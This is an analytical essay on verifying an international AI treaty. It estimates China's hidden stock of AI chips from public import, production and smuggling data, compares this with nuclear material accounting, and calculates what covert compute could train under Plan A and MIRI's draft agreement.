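Recorded imports exclude chips the state later re-exported. The table applies this to China at the end of 2025, before subtracting retired or declared chips. The figure for legal imports comes from ChinaTalk, and the other two come from Epoch AI.

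| Source of chips | Central estimate (million H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 |
| Huawei and Cambricon | 0.75 | 0.6–0.9 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 | 0.29–1.6 |
| Total | 1.87 | 1.5–2.8 |

The first two rows add up to the 1.2 million H100e that Epoch AI attributes to legal imports and domestic production. The range for the total is calculated by treating the three errors as independent. If inspectors knew the first two rows exactly, the range would still be about 1.5 to 2.8 million, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from smuggling.

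Retired chips make little difference so far. The A100s and A800s that China bought legally are among its oldest AI chips, and they total about 100,000 H100e by ChinaTalk's figures. If China claimed to have scrapped them all, inspectors would have trouble disproving it, but the range would fall by only 0.1 million.

ChinaTalk counts eight small Chinese designers that Epoch AI's database leaves out. The largest is Alibaba's T-Head, with about 470,000 chips. Together the eight account for about 160,000 H100e, which is less than 1% of the world's stock but more than 8% of China's. Leaving them out of a world total would do little harm, but inspectors drawing up a balance for China would have to find them.

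Inspectors would also have to avoid counting chips twice. China recorded imports of servers from Malaysia that Malaysia did not record as exports. If those servers held smuggled chips, an inspector who added Epoch AI's smuggling estimate to China's recorded imports would count them in both figures, overstating the total by about 180,000 H100e.

The balance also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's median estimate for these is about 1 million H100e, with a range from 0.6 to 1.8 million, which is larger than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. An agreement that left out the host countries would miss these chips, however carefully inspectors worked in China.

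### Which declarations would pass

Suppose inspectors reject a declaration as too low when the public evidence gives less than a 5% chance that the true stock is that small. They would then reject a Chinese declaration for the end of 2025 below about 1.5 million H100e and accept anything above it. If China declared 1.5 million, the number of chips it could hide would depend on how many it really had.

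| Chips actually smuggled | China's real stock | Hidden by declaring 1.5 million | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 million | 1.5 million | almost none | about 0% |
| 0.66 million | 1.9 million | 0.4 million | 2% |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 1.3 million | 6–7% |

If China's margin means the largest stock it could have hidden, it was therefore about 1.3 million H100e on this evidence. That figure assumes smuggling was at the top of Epoch AI's interval. In the central case, China could have hidden about 0.4 million. Even that is a larger share than the top of Plan A's range of 0.1% to 1.4%, but Plan A assumes that inspectors have company records and access to sites, while this balance uses only public evidence.

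The interval for smuggling may also be too narrow, because Epoch AI obtained it by averaging two estimates that share evidence. With the wider range of 190,000 to 1.9 million H100e, the margin would be about 1.7 million at most and nearly 0.5 million in the central case.

A stricter standard of proof would also help a cheater. If China insisted on documents for every shipment, it could declare only the servers that the Supermicro indictment explicitly places in China, about 29,000 H100e, and a few other well-documented shipments. That would leave out about 0.6 million of the 0.66 million H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate. A treaty would need to state whether statistical evidence can justify an inspection. Such evidence could reasonably justify one without being enough to establish a violation.

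Inspectors should test the total as well as the individual lines. If China declared the lowest plausible figure for each of the three lines in the balance, the total would be 1.3 million H100e, about 0.2 million below the lower end of the combined range. Each line would look acceptable by itself, but if the errors are independent, the chance that all three true values are that low is about 1 in 8,000 (0.05³).

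This test assumes that inspectors have reasonable ranges for each line. If they accepted the US Commerce Department's low estimate of Ascend production in 2025, China could leave out almost 0.4 million more H100e, which would double the hidden stock in the central case to about 0.8 million.

The Chinese government may already have published a figure to test against these estimates. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites an official speech that put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about 1 petaflop with 16-bit numbers, so if the figure is for 16-bit performance, it equals about 1.6 million H100e. A declaration of that size would be almost 0.3 million below the central estimate, but public evidence could not refute it. If the figure is for 8-bit performance, it equals only about 0.8 million H100e, less than the total from legal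 imports and domestic production alone. The comparison is rough because the official figure may cover different hardware.

A state can't be sure that a false declaration will remain believable, since new evidence may appear. ChinaTalk's model first gave a median of 240,000 H100e for chips smuggled in 2025. After the Supermicro indictment, the median rose 30% to 312,000. A government deciding what to leave out of its declaration would have to guess what prosecutors, defectors and journalists would reveal over the next several years.

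Better records could reduce the margin considerably. Suppose inspectors used Nvidia's serial numbers and buyers' records to narrow the estimate of smuggled chips to within 20% of 0.66 million. If the other rows stayed the same, the lower end of the balance would rise to about 1.7 million H100e, and China could hide about 0.2 million in the central case, or 1% of the world's stock. The uncertainty about Huawei would then be as large as that about smuggling, so inspectors would next have to look at Chinese factories.

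### How growth changes an old error

The number of chips that went missing before the end of 2025 is fixed, apart from those that later turn up or fail. The world's stock keeps growing, so they make up a shrinking share of it. The table shows this for the two hidden stocks calculated above.

| World stock | 0.4 million hidden H100e | 1.3 million hidden H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million (end of 2025) | 2% | 6.5% |
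| 40 million (September 2026) | 1% | 3.3% |
| 200 million (Plan A's scenario for 2029) | 0.2% | 0.7% |

If the total stock of AI chips keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, an old hidden stock's share of it halves about every nine months. This is one reason Plan A can give such low percentages for 2029 even though public evidence about the present is so poor.

An agreement could also stop a hidden stock from shrinking as a share of the total. If governments froze chip production when the world had 40 million H100e, a hidden stock of 1.3 million would remain 3.3% of the total until its chips wore out. Plan A lets governments keep building data centres, so old errors would keep shrinking as a share of the total. A strict halt would need a more accurate baseline than a treaty that allowed growth.

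Growth also doesn't reduce errors that governments repeat every year. If quarterly shipments keep growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, the latest year will account for about 60% of all chips ever sold. If governments misjudge each year's shipments by 15% and the errors are independent, the error in the total settles at about 10%. If the error is in the same direction every year, the total is also off by 15%.

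Smuggled chips will also remain a roughly constant share of the world's stock as long as smugglers divert the same fraction of each year's shipments, as they seem to have done since 2024.

The share falls only if inspectors track new chips much better than old ones. As the stock grew from 40 million to 200 million H100e, factories would ship 160 million. If inspectors lost track of 1% of those, another 1.6 million would be missing, more than the largest hidden stock in the table. If they lost track of 0.1%, only another 160,000 would be missing, and most of the uncertainty would still date from before the agreement.

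A hidden stock of 0.4 million H100e could also run the same models at the same speed even if growth in the world's total cut its share from 2% to 0.2%.

### What nuclear accounting can teach

Nuclear inspectors have worked with similar balances for decades. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states without nuclear weapons declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors check these declarations through measurements, surveillance and visits.

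At a plant that processes uranium or plutonium, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Even at a plant that has diverted nothing, the result is rarely exactly zero, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes and other equipment. Inspectors therefore compare the result with its standard error. They also compare it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

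At a large plant, the standard error can be many times a significant quantity. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the standard error is 1%, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Suppose inspectors want to make a false accusation in only 5% of years and to catch a diversion 95% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, they can do both only when the diversion is at least about 3.3 standard errors, or 264 kilograms. Cameras and seals are useful partly because they don't depend on this calculation.

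The same test works poorly for smuggled chips. The top of Epoch AI's interval is 5.5 times the bottom, which is a gap of 3.3 standard errors if the estimate is log-normal. Inspectors who accepted the same 5% risk of a false accusation could be 95% sure of catching China only if it declared less than a fifth of its smuggled chips. If 660,000 H100e were smuggled, China would have to hide about 540,000. Inspectors would have only about an even chance of detecting the 400,000 in the central case above.

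Estimates of old nuclear stockpiles are about as uncertain as estimates of chips. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent analysts, has put Russia's highly enriched uranium at about 680 tonnes, give or take 120. That 18% error equals more than 4,000 significant quantities. The United States and Russia nevertheless agreed to limit their nuclear forces. Baker explains that their treaties limited missiles and other weapons ready for use, which each side could count with satellites and on-site inspections without knowing the size of the other's uranium stock.

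An AI agreement could work in a similar way if it limited only very large, visible data centres, but not if it limited all AI chips. A hidden chip can be used as soon as it has power, cooling and a connection to other chips, whereas stored uranium still has to be made into a weapon.

Declared chips should be easier to account for than nuclear material, because they are separate objects with serial numbers, whereas staff at a plutonium plant have to measure liquids and powders. Inspectors with access to every rack could, in principle, count the chips without measurement error, much as American and Russian inspectors counted missiles. But even a perfect count at declared sites would miss undeclared chips kept elsewhere.

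Nuclear inspectors had the same weakness. According to Baker, the IAEA's original system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while under inspection. Governments then gave inspectors wider powers to look beyond declared facilities, and the strengthened system has had no known major failure, though only a few states have seriously tried to cheat it. Inspectors also receive tips from national intelligence agencies. Baker concludes that verifying limits on large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments first develop acceptable ways to inspect chips and set up at least a partial system.

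An unplugged chip is harder to find than uranium or plutonium, because it gives off nothing distinctive, whereas their radiation helps inspectors locate them. But a chip hidden in 2025 will probably have failed or become obsolete by the mid-2030s, while uranium hidden in 1980 is still usable today.

Nuclear inspectors can also compare any error with a quantity the IAEA has defined in kilograms. Chips have no agreed equivalent, so negotiators can't tell from a hidden margin of 0.4 million H100e alone whether their agreement would be safe.

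## How much hidden compute would matter

Negotiators would have to decide how to measure the threat from hidden chips before they could agree on how many to tolerate. The AI Futures Project mainly compares a hidden stock with the computing power of permitted developers, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worries about what the hidden chips could do by themselves. Plan A's scenario gives a covert Chinese project 500,000 H100e, which is tiny compared with what permitted developers have but very large judged by what it could do alone.

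### What 500,000 H100e could train

Analysts usually describe the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. For a stock of chips that runs for a year, the total is:

operations = H100e × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in a year

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that a run achieves in practice, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a large, well-managed run. With about 31.6 million seconds in a year, the result is:

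500,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁸ operations

The total would be 0.9 × 10²⁸ operations at 30% utilisation and 1.6 × 10²⁸ at 50%. Training in 16-bit numbers would give about half as many operations. None of these choices would move the total far from 10²⁸. A stock of 100,000 H100e would perform 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in a year.

Few developers now publish the size of their training runs. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice as many as OpenAI's GPT-4, to train the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s in 2024. The usual public estimate for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶. In a year, 500,000 H100e could do 25 times as much computing as the Grok 4 estimate, and 100,000 could do five times as much.

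The largest runs have presumably grown since. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, but it has little data on closed models after early 2025. If that trend has continued from Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 would take about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. A project with 500,000 H100e could do that much in four months, and one with 100,000 would need about 19 months.

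A covert project could not use all its chips for the final training run, because it would also need some for experiments and for generating training data. But even if it used only a third of its chips for that run, a project with 500,000 H100e could match the estimated size of today's largest run in about a year.

### How the stock compares with leading developers

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power the leading developers use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from other companies. The table gives central estimates in H100e, with 90% intervals for 2025.

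| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |

By these estimates, none of the three had 500,000 H100e at the end of 2024. Meta's AI laboratory, which is not in the table, had about 1 million a year later. The smaller stock of 100,000 H100e is roughly what OpenAI had at the end of 2023, and is the size of a cluster that Meta built in late 2024 to train frontier models.

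The comparison with totals understates what a covert project could do, because the companies use many of their chips to serve customers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI devoted about half of its computing power, or some 900,000 H100e, to research and development. A covert project would have no customers to serve, so with 500,000 H100e it would have had more than half as much computing power for research and development as OpenAI did.

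That comparison is a year old. Epoch AI cites forecasts for OpenAI and Anthropic that imply another year of roughly fourfold growth in 2026, which would give OpenAI about 7 million H100e. The hidden 500,000 would then be 7% of OpenAI's total, down from more than 100% two years earlier.

A share of the world's computing power can mislead. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the chips in operation, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. A stock of 500,000 H100e is about 1.2% of today's world total, but the 7% figure is more useful because a covert project competes with individual developers, not with every company that runs chatbots or recommends videos.

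### Why a small share might buy little

Plan A predicts that a covert project would fall behind because the permitted developers would keep getting more chips. In the interview summarised in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. He argues that a project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

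Plan A is designed partly to preserve that gap. AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms (the methods developers use to build and train models). A state can steal or copy an algorithm far more easily than it can obtain a million chips. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a team member says, "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". The plan therefore lets computing power grow while heavily restricting progress in algorithms.

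The reader whom the team member was answering was worried by the absolute size of the hidden stock. One rough estimate is that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. The team's median hidden stock, 1.5 million H100e, could therefore do the arithmetic of more than a million brains, and the reader feared that a project could run simulated minds much faster than real ones. Nobody knows how to write software that uses a chip as well as a brain uses its neurons, so the comparison is weak evidence about present methods. It does suggest that very capable AI could need much less computing power than today's developers use.

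If a leading developer in Plan A's scenario had the same share of the world's computing power as OpenAI had in 2025, it would have 20 to 30 million H100e out of 200 million, roughly 40 to 60 times as much as the covert project. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the covert project would need about three and a half years to match what the leader could train at the start of the deal. If regulation slowed progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, the project would need 9 or 10 years, by which time most of its original chips would probably have failed.

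The team's own estimate is similarly long but concerns a different milestone. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI and give their owner a decisive advantage. Under the plan, governments try to finish the safety work before a covert project could get that far.

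The share argument also assumes that the open projects keep advancing, but under Plan A the governments pause them in the mid-2030s, at AI about as capable as the best human experts. From then on, inspectors could no longer assume that a covert project was falling further behind, and the project could in principle go past the permitted limit. The other side would still have far more chips to run its own AI systems, including for defence and for finding the covert project.

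Stolen models could shorten the delay too. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, another part of the plan, warns that a leak of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would "greatly accelerate covert projects". A project that stole a leading model could skip the training run and use its chips to run or improve the model. The calculation for 10²⁸ operations would then be of little use for estimating how soon the project became dangerous.

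### When there is no frontier to fall behind

Some people would prefer an agreement that stops or reverses the growth of computing power. One reader of Plan A proposed that governments destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the most advanced machines in those factories. The reader estimated that a country would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading AI systems again, which would leave time to revive a broken deal.

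A member of the AI Futures Project team replied that this could be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make hidden chips more important. A covert project with 100,000 chips "doesn't really confer much geostrategic advantage in Plan A", the team member wrote, but in Plan S, the project's name for a much longer halt, "it might". The team member thus comes close to conceding the argument from absolute size for any strict halt.

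The team member imagines such a project in 2040. The rest of the world has learned to live without advanced chips, while the project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient since 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research. Its 100,000 chips would then do as much as 1 to 10 million chips running the 2030 algorithms. To get there, the algorithms would have to improve by only 1.3 to 1.6 times a year, much slower than the threefold rate.

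The reader was less worried, and put the chance of spies finding the project above 70%. Other governments would then probably bomb it. A clever AI system could also do less in a world without many robots or large data centres. To build drones or more chips, it would first need construction that satellites could see. Under Plan A, by contrast, a state could connect a secretly trained system to existing robots and data centres.

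This is a good objection to measuring danger by chips alone. It is strongest if the state needs factories or an army to exploit its advantage. It is weaker for a cyberattack, which might need only a hidden data centre and an internet connection. The team member did not claim to know which plan would cope better and said the project's models did not make the answer obvious.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Institute's draft, makes the plainest case that absolute size matters. It argues that risk comes from "the absolute number of unmonitored chips" as well as from their share of the total, in response to the objection that governments need not look for existing chips because new ones will soon far outnumber them.

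### Better algorithms on the same chips

A fixed stock of chips becomes more useful as algorithms improve. The table shows how many H100e a project would need to do in one year what 500,000 could do with today's methods. One column assumes that algorithms improve threefold each year, and the other assumes that regulation cuts this to 1.5-fold.

| Years of progress | Threefold each year | 1.5-fold each year |
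|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 56,000 | 220,000 |
| 5 | 2,100 | 66,000 |
| 10 | 8 | 8,700 |

The last row extends a trend much further than the evidence justifies, and a model that eight chips could train in 2036 would not necessarily be as good as one that now takes half a million. Still, the falling compute requirements explain why the Institute would restrict research as well as chips. If they kept falling threefold a year, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters to give the same assurance, and a limit of 16 H100e would have to drop below a single H100 within three years. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to matter, and the Institute doubts that governments could monitor those and would not want them to try.

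Progress may also come in jumps. The Institute cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A similar discovery could make a hidden stock of chips dangerous before governments had time to tighten their limits.

People who disagree about Plan A often disagree about how much of this progress a small project could make or use. One critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion thinks researchers will probably find a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. If so, counting chips could not protect anyone. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese researchers were working in each other's laboratories when the algorithm was found, both governments would know it and either could run it in secret.

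A third participant, who sides with the paper, says that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, meaning that it takes large amounts of computing power to discover or use. If so, a small project would get only a tenth of the usual improvement, measured logarithmically, and ten years of progress would make its chips 3 times as useful instead of 59,000 times.

However, this would be less reassuring for a stock of 500,000 H100e than for a university's few dozen chips. The leading laboratories made much of their recent progress with 500,000 H100e or less, so a project with that much computing power could repeat many of their experiments if it could recruit people who knew how.

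### How strict the agreement is

Under the Institute's draft, nobody could train a model using more than 10²⁴ operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Owners could not keep more than 16 H100e together outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The table shows how quickly hidden stocks of different sizes could perform 10²⁴ operations, again at 40% utilisation.

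| Hidden stock (H100e) | Operations in a year | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 × 10²³ | 2.5 years |
| 40 | 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 15 days |
| 100,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 3.5 hours |
| 500,000 | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 42 minutes |

The times for the largest stocks are purely theoretical, since no developer would organise a training run that way. But a project with 40 H100e, one-millionth of the present world stock, could break the limit in a year. Even a cluster of 16 could reach the lower threshold of 10²² in nine days. No inspectorate could account for the world's chips precisely enough to rule out violations this small. Distributed training would make detection harder still, because searches based on the size of a site would be less effective.

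Breaking the limit would not in itself be a catastrophe. People can already download two models that exceeded it, DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. The Institute set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous AI. A government could therefore accept some risk of small violations and still insist that no hidden project approach the scale of today's largest training runs.

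The next table turns several such standards into a tolerable hidden stock. The standards are illustrations, since no government has adopted any of them.

| Standard for the hidden project | Largest tolerable stock (H100e) |
|---|---|
| No more than a tenth of the leading developer's computing power, in Plan A's 2029 scenario | 2–3 million |
| The same standard today | 700,000 |
| Cannot match today's largest run in five years, with no progress in algorithms | 32,000 |
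| The same, with algorithms three years further on at the threefold rate | 1,200 |
| Cannot perform 10²⁴ operations in a year | 40 |

The first two rows suit an agreement that lets computing power grow. By that standard, the 500,000 H100e in Plan A's scenario would be tolerable, as would nearly all of the team's interval for what China could hide. The third row suits a halt. It assumes that the project lasts five years, because its chips would probably wear out by then, and that today's largest run used 4 × 10²⁷ operations.

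A halt that began now would thus need to account for chips to within around 30,000 H100e, less than 0.1% of the world's stock. Public evidence is far less precise. In the central case for the end of 2025, China could have left 400,000 H100e undeclared without contradicting that evidence, and even much better records of smuggling would still have allowed it to hide about 200,000. Either amount could match today's largest training run within a year, if the estimate of that run's size is right.

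A team member suggests an intermediate option, a version of Plan A that limits AI mainly by restricting computing power, and argues that it would be easier to enforce. One supporter of a similar idea thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years. Governments can control factories more easily than ideas, but algorithms would keep improving. Because permitted developers would gain few chips, a hidden stock would keep its share of the total, and better algorithms would make it more capable every year. Inspectors would therefore need to keep reducing the amount of hidden compute they could tolerate.

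The Institute does not expect a chip count to be enough on its own. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and watch for researchers who disappeared into secret work. Inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method could reveal forbidden research. A state with 100,000 hidden chips would still have to secretly find people to use them.

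Declared chips can matter more than hidden ones if a state openly breaks the agreement. China's total is perhaps 4 million H100e, eight times the covert stock in Plan A's scenario, and the Institute's draft would let those chips keep running existing models under supervision. The draft acknowledges that a government could seize them and start training quickly, leaving others little time to respond. If governments had instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. A state that had hidden 100,000 chips would then start with perhaps the largest working stock in the world.
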